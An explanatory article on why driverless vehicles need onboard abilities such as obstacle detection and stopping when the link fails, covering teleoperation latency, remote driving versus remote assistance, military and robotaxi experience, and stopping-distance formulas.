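# The minimum onboard competence a driverless vehicle needs before it works among people

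## Remote control, remote help and onboard competence

A driverless vehicle moves with no driver aboard. Robotaxis, warehouse trucks, mine haulers, delivery robots, military ground vehicles, drones and crewless vessels are all driverless, but they divide the work of driving between machine and people in very different ways. At one extreme, a remote operator steers, brakes and accelerates over a radio link, and the vehicle has little more than motors and a camera. At the other, onboard hardware and software do all the driving, and a remote person answers an occasional question.

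A driver in a control room might steer an empty-cabbed tractor as it moves trailers around a freight yard at 15 kilometres an hour, watching the picture from its front camera. Loaders and lorry drivers looking for the office cross the yard on foot. If the picture freezes just as someone steps out from behind a trailer eight metres ahead, the screen will still show an empty lane. The tractor covers a little over four metres every second, so the driver has about two seconds to notice the frozen picture and brake, and the braking command may not get through. Nothing in the yard will stop the tractor if it cannot detect the person or the loss of the link by itself.

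Cases like this one lie behind the common claim that a driverless vehicle needs some ability of its own before it moves among people. The claim has three parts, all of which depend on onboard competence, meaning what the vehicle can sense, decide and do without help from a person or a radio link. The first is that remote control alone is inadequate near people, and that operators will not accept vehicles that can only obey remote commands. The second is that there is a smallest adequate set of onboard abilities, called the baseline, and that engineers can say what belongs in it. The third is that the work of the people who remain shifts from driving to supervision. How far it shifts depends on neglect time, which is how long a supervisor can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

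Companies do put remotely operated vehicles into service, so the part about refusal needs testing. *Rheinmetall and MIRA Launch Pilot of Future Mobility Pilot* (Larkin, 2026) reports a trial on public roads in Düsseldorf with the local transport company and the airport, and TechRadar's *Kia's remotely-operated car-sharing trial takes the pain out of parking* covers a similar one with shared cars.

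### Station, link and vehicle

Any remotely operated vehicle is part of a system with three components. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) takes this model from the roboticist Alan Winfield, who listed an operator interface, a communication link and a robot. For road vehicles, these are the operator station with screens and controls, a wireless connection such as a 5G network, and the vehicle.

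Each component can put the pedestrian at risk. The station gives a reduced view to the operator, who knows the scene only through displayed sensor data. The link adds delay and sometimes drops out, and Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a connection reliable enough for a safety case to depend on. The vehicle may lack working sensors or brakes. But it is the only component in the yard with the pedestrian, so any protection that must work when the link fails has to be on board.

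Latency is the time an event at the vehicle takes to appear to the remote operator, plus the time the operator's command takes to reach the vehicle. Adams (1961) worked out its effect on a driver in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*. If the delay each way is θ, the operator at time t sees the scene as it was at t − θ, and a command sent at t takes effect at t + θ, so the operator has to steer for a moment 2θ later than the one on the screen. Adams noted that people can partly compensate by remembering their recent commands and using them to predict the vehicle's motion. Remembering those commands doesn't help the operator predict where a pedestrian will be, because the pedestrian's motion doesn't follow from them.

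### From radio control to the Stanford Cart

Radio control began with the operator in sight of the machine. Nikola Tesla steered a model boat by radio before an audience in New York in 1898, and in 1925 the Houdina Radio Control company sent an empty car along Broadway with its operator in a second car close behind. At such distances, the operator can watch the machine directly and the signal delay is too short to notice. According to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reserves the term "remote control" for this arrangement and uses "teleoperation" where the operator works from sensor feedback. Writers on road vehicles seldom make this distinction.

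A lunar rover would have neither advantage. NASA's Project Prospector assumed that someone on Earth could drive one by television, and *Stanford Cart* (Earnest, 2012) recounts how Adams, then a graduate student, built a small camera-carrying cart in 1960–61 to test this. A loop of magnetic tape delayed the steering commands by about two and a half seconds, the round trip to the Moon. Drivers over-steered and could not control the cart reliably above about 0.3 km/h, a speed at which it rolls some 20 centimetres before a correction takes effect. By 1963 another student, Paul Braisted, had added a computer that drew a bright dot on the screen where the cart would be when the current command arrived, which raised the workable speed to 8 km/h. But if speed multiplied by latency exceeds the distance to an obstacle that the operator has not yet seen, no command can arrive in time. At 8 km/h and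 lunar delay that distance is about five and a half metres, before any allowance for braking. A better radio could not have shortened it, because the delay came from the speed of light, so the remaining remedy was to have a machine detect the obstacles. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes a program that did so. In 1979 the cart crossed a room full of chairs without human help in about five hours, moving a metre at a time and pausing ten to fifteen minutes between moves. The competence was still not strictly onboard, because the program ran on a laboratory mainframe that exchanged pictures and commands with the cart by radio.

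### Who is doing the driving

Most of the current vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. It is based on the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing a destination. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can do this whole task for a sustained time, at least under stated conditions. Those conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, are its operational design domain (ODD).

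SAE International defines remote driving as the real-time performance of part or all of the driving task by a remote driver, and notes that "Remote driving is not driving automation." Brettin and colleagues stress that a remotely driven vehicle needs no ADS, and the yard tractor has none. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle whose ADS has met a situation it cannot manage, but the ADS still does all the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane. The remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed.

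In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, distinguished remote driving from remote assistance using the example of a double-parked car that a vehicle can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. If someone in the operations centre steers and brakes with a joystick, that is remote driving. If the same person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the pass by itself, that is remote assistance. If the operator's video freezes, the vehicle loses its driver only during remote driving, because during remote assistance it is driving itself.

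Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, describe two kinds of remote driving. In continuous remote driving, a person drives the entire trip and the vehicle has no ADS to fall back on. In event-based remote driving, an ADS drives most of the trip, requests a human driver when it meets a situation it cannot handle, and resumes driving afterwards. Brettin and colleagues point out that this ADS may be unfit to take over if the link fails while the person is driving, because it requested help on reaching the edge of its ODD.

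The terms for remote operation are still unsettled. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) found that standards bodies and companies used them inconsistently, and the press mixes them up too. Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026), a Norwegian article with a photograph of Waymo robotaxis, calls today's self-driving cars a kind of remote-controlled taxi, steered from abroad "with steering wheel or buttons". The difference between the wheel and the buttons is roughly the difference between remote driving and remote assistance. Waymo and Zoox say their remote staff advise a vehicle that keeps driving itself. The industry now treats this as a distinct job, with training guidance in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026).

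However, the SAE levels are a poor measure of onboard competence because they cover only sustained driving. Automatic emergency braking acts only momentarily, when a collision is imminent, so it does not raise a vehicle above Level 0. Adding it to the yard tractor would not change the tractor's level, even though the person behind the trailer would be much less likely to be hurt.

### The modes in between

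*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts research designs by which parts of the driving task the person takes over. The table follows that scheme and adds an unaided ADS for comparison. It lists the survey's "shared control" under its older name, safeguarded teleoperation, in which a person drives remotely and the vehicle blocks or alters commands that would cause a collision.

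| Mode | What the person does | What the vehicle must do itself | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Carry out the commands | Remote driving |
| Safeguarded teleoperation | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Detect obstacles or free space; override dangerous commands | Remote driving |
| Trajectory guidance | Watches the scene; sends a path with speeds | Follow the path | Remote driving |
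| Waypoint guidance | Marks points on a map or camera image | Detect its surroundings; plan and follow a course near the points | Remote assistance |
| Interactive path planning | Picks one of several suggested paths | Detect its surroundings; compute, refine and follow paths | Remote assistance |
| Perception modification | Marks an area as free or blocked | All the rest of the driving task | Remote assistance |
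| ADS without help | Nothing, inside the ODD | The whole driving task | Driving automation |

The rows are not ordered by safety. A vehicle under trajectory guidance needs less perception than one under safeguarded teleoperation, and in its basic form it will drive into anything that has moved onto its path since the operator drew it. However, in a design that Majstorović and colleagues attribute to Gnatzig, the operator sends the path in segments of a few metres, and the vehicle stops at the end of the last segment unless another has arrived. It therefore stops by default if the link fails. A vehicle under safeguarded teleoperation can detect a pedestrian but needs a separate provision for losing the link. The tractor in the yard needs to be able both to detect people and to stop when the link fails.

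Onboard safeguards vary in how much they are allowed to do. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) describes a vehicle whose operator had full control in benign situations, while an onboard safeguarder changed or overrode commands in hazardous ones. The system also guarded against rollover and watched for faults such as a stalled motor. The remotely driven wheelchair in *AVD* (2026) has a much more limited onboard monitor, which can halt the chair, apply the brake and alert the operator, but cannot start or steer the chair. It is specified to act when a laser measures an obstacle within 50 centimetres in the direction of travel. The monitor works even when the remote link does not, and the chair acts on remote commands only while they are fresh. This is close to the minimum that could be called a safeguard, and it suits a slow machine, whereas the tractor would cover those 50 centimetres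 in about an eighth of a second.

Towards the other end of the table, the vehicle depends less on the link from moment to moment. Majstorović and colleagues note that waypoint guidance tolerates network delay better than direct control but leads to stop-and-go driving. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025), the operator works directly with the vehicle's own planner, which lowers mental demand and reduces the risk from a mistaken human input, but also ties the remote system closely to one maker's software. When an ADS cannot or should not continue, it may have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a stable stop.

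Ships have their own scales of autonomy. The National Academies reproduce one from a UK industry code for small vessels. It runs from "Operated", where humans do all the thinking, through "Delegated", where the vessel announces an action and carries it out unless the operator objects in time, to "Autonomous". The International Maritime Organization's third degree of autonomy is a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers aboard. That definition specifies where the crew is, but not what the ship can do if it loses the crew's signal.

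### Operators and bystanders

The word "operator" covers two parties, and either can refuse a vehicle. A remote operator is the person who drives, helps or supervises it from a distance. A fleet operator is the organisation that runs the vehicles and is responsible for them. SAE International lists the fleet operator's work as checking that vehicles are ready, dispatching them, arranging remote assistance and repairs, and dealing with police and emergency services. A remote operator may refuse because the picture is poor, the delay is long, or they might be at the controls when someone gets hurt. The fleet operator has to consider wages for one driver per moving vehicle, claims for damages, and whether an insurer or a licensing authority will agree. Drivers may dread a vehicle that their company is content with, or be comfortable with one that it cannot afford to run, so evidence about whether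 one party accepts a vehicle is weak evidence about whether the other will.

The people near the vehicle also differ. Some are trained co-workers who know its routes, wear bright clothing and can find the emergency stop. Others never agreed to be near it and may not know that its cab is empty. Brettin and colleagues describe a case involving both groups, in which a remote operator loses the connection while guiding a car through roadworks. The car might hit the construction workers, or brake so hard that the driver behind runs into it. A site manager can brief the workers beforehand but not the driver. Similarly, a rule in the freight yard about staying behind a painted line protects the loader who has learned it, but not a lorry driver who is looking for the office and doesn't know the rule.

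## Why full remote control alone is not enough

If the lorry driver looking for the office walks out from behind a trailer, the tractor's camera has to send video to a person in another building, who then has to send a command back to the brakes. Each step takes time, and some lose information that a driver in the cab would have had.

### From the camera to the brakes

A camera running at 30 frames a second takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, so someone who steps out just after one picture does not appear until the next. A processor on the tractor then compresses the video, which is too bulky to send raw over a mobile network, and some fine detail is lost. The video travels over the uplink to the control room, where a computer decompresses it and shows it on a screen.

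Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, tested how video travels through this part of the loop on a test network in Modena, Italy, where optical fibre joins roadside radio units. Their car drove laps at an average of 30 km/h and sent its video through the roadside units and over the 5G mobile network at the same time. Short-range radio was usually faster when the car was near a roadside unit, but 5G reached much further. Both links had occasional gaps. When calculating how much video got through, the team counted any packet that took more than 100 milliseconds as late or lost.

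Timing the network alone underestimates the delay, because the camera, the compression and the screen add to it. Cauchi and colleagues therefore also used a lamp and a light sensor in a laboratory to measure "glass-to-glass" latency, the time from the camera's sensor to the operator's display. They note that remote driving systems typically aim for an end-to-end latency of 100 to 150 milliseconds.

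The operator then has to notice the person, decide to brake and press the pedal, which takes far longer than the electronics do. The command goes back over the downlink and can travel faster than the video because it is a much smaller message. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven American companies. One of them, the robotaxi company Motional, reported a delay of 300 milliseconds from vehicle to remote assistant and 80 in the other direction. Finally, a computer on the vehicle applies the brakes.

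Video can mislead a remote operator even when it arrives on time. McGovern and Miller (1989), in *Vision System Testing for Teleoperated Vehicles*, had volunteers drive a Jeep by remote control over an off-road course at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The fixed camera had a field of view of about 42 degrees. Eight metres ahead, it showed a strip about six metres wide, and the operator could not see anyone standing outside it. A second camera turned with the steering and could sweep 102 degrees, but it showed only 42 at any moment.

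McGovern and Miller also showed the volunteers a video of an approach to two columns, and asked how far away they were and whether the Jeep would fit between them. The volunteers typically overestimated the distance, and when they misjudged the gap, they tended to overestimate its width. Both errors make a collision more likely. The screen had only about 250 lines of resolution, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about a modern station with several sharp cameras. But a modern operator still works from a flat picture, and usually cannot feel the vehicle lean or its wheel touch a kerb.

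### How far the vehicle travels before it brakes

The cost of the loop in metres is easy to work out. If a vehicle moves at speed v, the link delay in both directions adds up to L, and the operator takes r seconds to react, the vehicle covers a distance of

d = v × (L + r)

before braking begins. As an illustration, take a vehicle at 5 m/s (18 km/h), a link delay of 0.25 seconds and a human reaction of 1.5 seconds. It travels 5 × 1.75 = 8.75 metres before the brakes come on. An onboard system that detects the same person and reacts in 0.3 seconds lets it travel 1.5 metres. The distance needed to stop once the brakes are on comes on top of both figures.

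The table applies the same assumed delays to other speeds.

| Speed | Distance covered during the link delay alone | Distance before a remote operator's braking begins | Distance before onboard braking begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 0.4 m | 2.9 m | 0.5 m |
| 16 km/h | 1.1 m | 7.8 m | 1.3 m |
| 18 km/h (5 m/s) | 1.25 m | 8.75 m | 1.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 m | 24.3 m | 4.2 m |

At 5 m/s, human reaction time accounts for 7.5 of the 8.75 metres, and a driver in the cab would also travel those 7.5 metres before reacting. This arithmetic therefore supports automatic braking on every vehicle, with or without a driver aboard. The case against remote driving in particular depends on the extra 1.25 metres, the poorer view, and the possibility that the delay will suddenly grow.

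Driving slowly makes up for some of this. The remote operator in the example would have to stay below about 3.1 km/h for the vehicle to cover no more than 1.5 metres before braking. With a perfect link, the limit would rise only to 3.6 km/h, which is still slower than most people walk.

Low speed is no help if the link fails completely, because a slow tractor that goes on obeying its last command still doesn't stop.

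### What delay does to steering

Delay also makes steering worse, even when it is much shorter than the Stanford Cart's. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes lane changes at 0.65 and 1.2 m/s, indoors and on an outdoor road with a five-degree bank. On the banked road, at 1.2 m/s (a slow walk) with a 500-millisecond delay, the vehicle's inner wheel crossed the lane border by about 15 centimetres. The vehicle had moved only 60 centimetres during the delay. In a separate test on a closed track, the operator set a heading and a desired speed, and the system handled the rest. In that test, the vehicle stayed within the borders as latency rose, although control became harder at the higher speeds.

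Slow human reactions are only part of the cause. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes a simulation in which a computer program, rather than a person, steered a car to keep it in its lane, using camera images sent over a delayed network. The program also performed worse as the delay grew, and the decline was nonlinear, so good results at a short delay are a poor guide to results at a longer one.

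Variation in the delay matters as well as its average. Cauchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators coped better with a small, steady delay than with a changing one, presumably because they can learn to allow for a steady delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) summarises research that links network congestion and latency spikes to unstable steering, late braking and disoriented operators. It adds that too little is known about how network faults affect an operator's accuracy, so the safe limits are still unclear.

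The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standard for the latency of remote assistance, and companies have set their own limits. The office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous. Companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333. Both figures are for remote assistance, where a late message is less dangerous than in remote driving. Tesla, whose remote staff may drive its vehicles, gave no figure.

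A Swiss trial found that remote operators could tolerate much longer delays at very low speed. In *When no one is behind the wheel*, Sauvain interviewed the trial's leaders, Roland Scherwey and Raphael Murri, about the minimum requirements they had drawn up for the Swiss roads authority. In slalom and parking tests, remote operators drove a LOXO delivery vehicle and a shuttle from a university in Bern at no more than 6 km/h. Delays of up to 850 milliseconds caused no significant loss of steering precision. At 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds, the operators could still manoeuvre but had to concentrate harder.

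At 6 km/h a vehicle covers 1.4 metres in 850 milliseconds, more than twice the 60 centimetres associated with a lane violation on the banked road. The two results are compatible because the vehicles, tasks and room for error differed. No single delay can therefore mark the boundary between safe and unsafe remote driving.

The Swiss result is also weak evidence for remote control on its own, because both vehicles could brake for obstacles automatically. In one test, each vehicle made an emergency stop for a harmless object, such as a branch or a plastic bag. The operator then took over and either steered round it or, with the LOXO vehicle, drove over it at less than 1 km/h. The operator had to judge whether the object mattered only after the vehicle had stopped itself. Sauvain does not record whether the automatic braking stayed on while the operator was driving.

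Steering between markers is also an easier test than reacting to a pedestrian. With a delay of 850 milliseconds and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a vehicle at 6 km/h covers 3.9 metres before it starts to brake. Scherwey and Murri intended remote driving only for freeing a stuck vehicle, and said there were no tested concepts for doing it at higher speeds.

### What operators have objected to

Organisations that run driverless vehicles had reasons to want more onboard competence long before robotaxis. In July 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held a workshop on levels of autonomy for officials from several government departments, the armed services and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, by Huang, Messina and Albus, summarised the reasons for the demand.

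They considered it unrealistic to expect to drive a vehicle remotely, partly because sending back so much data would take too much bandwidth. In a tunnel there might be no signal, and on a stealth mission the vehicle might have to keep radio silence.

Another problem was danger to the staff, who might have to stand near a hazard to watch a vehicle closely, or might stop paying attention to their own safety. The last problem was workload. The vehicles in use at the time needed close control by highly trained people, sometimes more than one per vehicle, who had little attention left for their own part of the mission.

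The bandwidth objection is now much weaker in cities, where the Modena car sent usable video over a 5G network while driving at 30 km/h. It still applies underground, in remote country and wherever an enemy is jamming the radio. The other two objections do not depend on network quality, and both came up again two decades later in the US Army's trials of its Robotic Combat Vehicle.

The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle was meant to be an armed vehicle with no crew that would go ahead of the soldiers. The Army wanted software to do most of the navigation eventually, but expected the first vehicles to depend on a radio "tether". Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024) describes a demonstration at Fort Irwin, California, in which five soldiers in a control vehicle followed two robots. One soldier drove, and two operated each robot. This arrangement took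 two and a half people per robot and kept all five soldiers near the front.

Remote control also had a short range. In open country the soldiers had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of the robots, and trees or buildings could cut that to 500. At such distances, an enemy able to fire directly at the robots might also be able to hit the control vehicle. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who had led work on the requirements, said the soldiers needed to be further back. He also warned that the Army could not reserve a large part of its network for robots.

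A satellite link would solve the range problem but add delay. Major General Glenn Dean, who oversaw the Army's ground combat programmes, worried about latency above roughly 250 milliseconds. Soldiers riding in a control vehicle at 20 mph might overcorrect the robot's steering, and a shot fired from the robot could miss its target and hit something else. At that speed, a vehicle travels about 2.2 metres in 250 milliseconds. Dean added that the delay would not matter in most tactical situations.

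These officers intended to keep developing the vehicle, and they looked for jobs it could do while staying close to its operators, such as laying smoke or clearing a path through a minefield. The Army cancelled the programme in 2025, before the vehicle was due to be fielded, so there is no record of whether ordinary units would have accepted that limit.

Others in the Army had argued for using remotely controlled vehicles without waiting for better software. *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare* (Wallace and Mills, 2021) responded to a war game, run by the research organisation RAND, in which a rifle company with robots fought an entrenched enemy. In the first round, soldiers could control the robots only when they had a direct line of sight and the enemy was not jamming the signal, and each control vehicle could handle only two robots. In the second round, the robots found positions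 and attacked by themselves. The journalist David Axe concluded from the results that remotely controlled vehicles were in some ways worse than both crewed and autonomous ones.

Wallace and Mills disagreed, and considered the result a foregone conclusion because the game's autonomous robots always did what the players wanted, which no real system did. The Army would need years of practice to learn how to use robots, they wrote, and waiting for full autonomy would delay that. Meanwhile soldiers would keep checking for chemical weapons and breaching obstacles under fire, which a remotely controlled machine could do instead. Both worked for organisations developing these vehicles, so they had an interest in seeing them fielded. But their argument shows how much acceptance depends on the alternative, since an imperfect robot may be welcome if it replaces a soldier walking into a minefield.

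Magnuson's *Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports a conference at which DARPA's Stuart Young was more critical. Young called the robots of the time "too slow" and "too brittle", meaning that they stopped altogether when they could not work out how to move by themselves. He thought autonomous manoeuvre was not mature enough for the armed services to include such vehicles in their plans. His position is closer to rejecting the vehicles, but he was objecting to their poor onboard competence, and avoiding obstacles off-road was one of their main weaknesses.

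### Robotaxis that crashed under remote control

Crash reports filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) are a rare source of information on remote driving on public streets. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. In a letter to Markey that TechSpot reported, the company said that a remote operator may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph (about 16 km/h). That limit is more than two and a half times the highest speed in the Swiss trial.

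*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) collects the company's accounts of 17 incidents, two of which happened under remote control. In one of them, in July 2025, a robotaxi had stopped on the right-hand side of a street with a safety monitor (an employee who rides along) on board. A remote operator took over, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

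NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) describes the other case. In January 2026 a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took control of the stationary car, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping a wing and a tyre.

The third collision happened in Houston in May 2026, after a car with no passenger stopped on a dead-end road. According to NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), the car went onto a grassy slope while getting remote help, and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator tried to recover the car. This was Tesla's first report to record the driver or operator as remote, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

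By late November 2026, the count of collisions under remote driving had risen to five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla. In four of the five, the robotaxi had already stopped or could not continue before the person took over. Motorhead found no collision under remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, but this is not evidence that their remote staff drive better, because those staff do not normally drive at all. Electrek reports that Waymo does have a tool with which specially trained staff can prompt a stuck car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. The company told Markey that it had never used this tool outside training.

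Five collisions are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often its remote operators drive. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Crash reports also leave out interventions that went well, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision would be true of any set of crash reports.

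The causes are also uncertain. The fence, the barricade and the stump were all stationary, so a narrow or flat view of the scene seems a likelier explanation than a slow response. The operator in Houston apparently did not see the stump. Delayed steering may have contributed, but the reports give no latency figures.

The reports on these three crashes also do not specify whether any automatic braking or obstacle avoidance was working. The January report lists the ADS as "Verified Engaged" and the operator type as "None", but in its written account a remote operator was controlling the car. NHTSA sorts crashes by the type of automation engaged before the crash began, so the "Verified Engaged" entry does not establish that the car was checking the operator's commands. The remote operators might have been driving without any safeguard, or with one that missed the obstacle.

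### Where people accept remote control

Remote driving is nevertheless used, including on ordinary streets. Vay, a Berlin company, started a commercial service in Las Vegas in 2024. A remote driver brings a rental car to the customer, who drives it for the trip, and a remote driver can take over again afterwards. The car does not drive itself, but Vay says that it can stop itself if the connection fails, so it has at least one of the two abilities missing from the tractor in the freight yard.

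Several other things make the service easier to accept. The car is usually empty while the remote driver is driving it, so there is usually no passenger to injure. Each driver handles one car at a time, and the company can keep to streets with good mobile coverage. Vay's cars are production models of a kind often sold with automatic emergency braking, but this does not show that the braking works under remote control, which matters a good deal to pedestrians.

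Ukraine's army has accepted ground robots with much less onboard competence. They carry ammunition and food to the front, bring back wounded soldiers and lay mines, and many do little more than follow an operator's commands over a radio or satellite link. If the link fails, the robot may be lost. Units accept this because the alternative is often to send people along a road that enemy drones are watching. Such a road also has few bystanders, and the army can replace a robot more easily than a soldier. Losing the link is much more serious when the robot is carrying a wounded soldier.

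In some underground mines, an operator on the surface drives a loader through tunnels that nobody else may enter. Gates and sensors guard the entrances, and the system stops the machine if someone goes through. Many of these loaders also stop when they lose the signal, and some travel along the tunnels by themselves, so the operator controls only the digging. The loader does not need to recognise a pedestrian as long as the barrier works. A freight yard full of visiting lorry drivers cannot easily rely on a barrier in this way.

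In some places, people accept remotely controlled vehicles that have little or no ability to detect obstacles. In the mine there is nobody to hit, and in Ukraine using people instead would be more dangerous. Vay's cars drive among pedestrians, so its service is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the claim that operators will not accept such vehicles. But the cars do not rely on remote control alone, since they can stop themselves when the link fails.

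### Refusal, preference and prohibition

The claim that operators "will not accept" remote-only vehicles could mean that they refuse to use them, would prefer something better, or are not allowed by law to use them. The evidence is strongest for preference. The officials at the 2003 workshop wanted more autonomy while their organisations were still using remotely controlled machines, and the Army continued with its combat vehicle for some time after learning how short the tether was.

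Cost also gives fleet operators a reason not to rely on remote driving alone. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A remote-only fleet of that size would need a driver for every moving car. Remote driving can still pay if each car needs it for only a few minutes between customers, as Vay's cars do.

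Clear refusals to use remote driving are harder to find. Waymo comes closest, since it has a tool for moving a stuck car remotely and has chosen not to use it on the road. But Waymo's cars can drive themselves, which makes remote driving easy to give up, so a company without an automated driving system might not make the same choice.

In Switzerland, Scherwey and Murri explained to Sauvain, someone in the country has to monitor a driverless vehicle in real time and may drive it manually only temporarily and in exceptional situations. A vehicle that needed a remote driver for the whole trip would not meet those conditions. The Swiss ordinance also treats a remote operator as the vehicle's driver while they are steering it, which gives the operator a personal reason to want a vehicle that can brake for a pedestrian by itself. In the United States, Markey's staff found no federal standards for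 remote assistance operations, so Tesla's 10 mph limit is a company rule.

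## Detecting an obstacle and stopping in time

The first ability in the baseline is to detect an obstacle in the vehicle's path and stop before reaching it, without human help. Whether a vehicle can do this depends on how far away it detects the obstacle, how quickly it responds and how hard it can brake.

### The stopping condition

Suppose a vehicle is moving at v metres per second when an obstacle comes within range of its sensors. The onboard system takes t seconds to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes, and in that time the vehicle covers v × t metres. The brakes then slow it at a steady rate of a metres per second squared. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a) metres. If m is a safety margin in metres, the detection range R must satisfy

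R > v·t + v²/(2a) + m

The vehicle in the earlier example travelled at 5 m/s and responded in 0.3 seconds. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it covers 1.5 metres while responding and 4.2 while braking. With a margin of one metre, it has to detect the obstacle about 6.7 metres away. At 10 m/s, it covers 3 metres while responding and 16.7 while braking, so it has to detect the obstacle about 20.7 metres away with the same margin. Doubling the speed roughly tripled the detection distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

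The tractor in the freight yard was travelling at 15 km/h when someone stepped out eight metres ahead. With the same brakes and a working link, a remote operator would need 10.2 metres to stop it, while an onboard system would need 4.1. If a wet surface or a heavy trailer halved the deceleration, the onboard system would need 7.0 metres and would stop one metre short of the person.

Engineers can also turn the formula round to find the highest safe speed for a given detection range:

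v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a(R − m))

The table gives approximate results for a response time of 0.3 seconds and a margin of one metre.

| Detection range | Highest safe speed, braking at 3 m/s² | Highest safe speed, braking at 1.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 5 m | 15 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 10 m | 23 km/h | 17 km/h |
| 20 m | 35 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 40 m | 52 km/h | 37 km/h |

The response time is easy to underestimate because it includes the wait for the sensor's next scan. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes a truck that crossed open meadows at up to 35 km/h using a laser scanner. The scanner swept once a second, and processing and planning took about another second. If an obstacle came into range just after a sweep, the truck could therefore travel for two seconds, or 19 metres, before responding. Braking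 at 3 m/s² would bring the total to about 36 metres, including a safety margin. The scanner detected large obstacles at 40 to 50 metres, so the truck could not have gone much faster safely. The experimenters blamed the slow scanning and processing for limiting its speed.

### People who move

A person may walk towards the vehicle while it is still braking. Roboticists therefore use a condition called passive safety, under which the vehicle must be at rest before any contact happens. In 2013, Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, proved how much distance this takes. In the symbols above, with A for the vehicle's greatest acceleration and V for the greatest speed of any person or other obstacle, the distance D between them must satisfy

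D > v²/(2a) + (A/a + 1)(A·t²/2 + v·t) + V·(t + (v + A·t)/a)

The term v²/(2a) is the braking distance from the current speed. The middle term accounts for the possibility that the vehicle accelerates for the whole response time and then has to brake off the extra speed. The term with V is the distance someone could cover before the vehicle stops if they headed straight for it. If A and V are zero, the bound reduces to the earlier formula without its margin.

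For the vehicle at 5 m/s, suppose A is 1 m/s² and people walk at up to 1.5 m/s. The three terms are then 4.17, 2.06 and 3.10 metres, which add up to 9.3 metres. If someone might run at 5 m/s, the total rises to 16.6 metres.

The proof treats driving as a loop. On each pass, every obstacle may take any direction and any speed up to V. The vehicle may always brake, and it may stay put if it has stopped. It may choose a new path or acceleration only if every obstacle is farther away than the bound. If no new path meets that condition, the vehicle can still brake along its previous path, which met it earlier. Everything then moves for at most t seconds before the next pass. Mitsch and colleagues showed that after every pass, either the vehicle is at rest or every obstacle is more than v²/(2a) + V·v/a away, which is enough room to stop. They worked through the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem-proving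 program. The proof holds for all values of the symbols, whereas a road test covers only the cases someone tries.

Mitsch and colleagues also allowed for imperfect equipment. If the vehicle's estimate of its position may be wrong by half a metre, the bound grows by half a metre. If the brakes may deliver only half their nominal force, the bound in the example grows far more, from 9.3 metres to 16.7.

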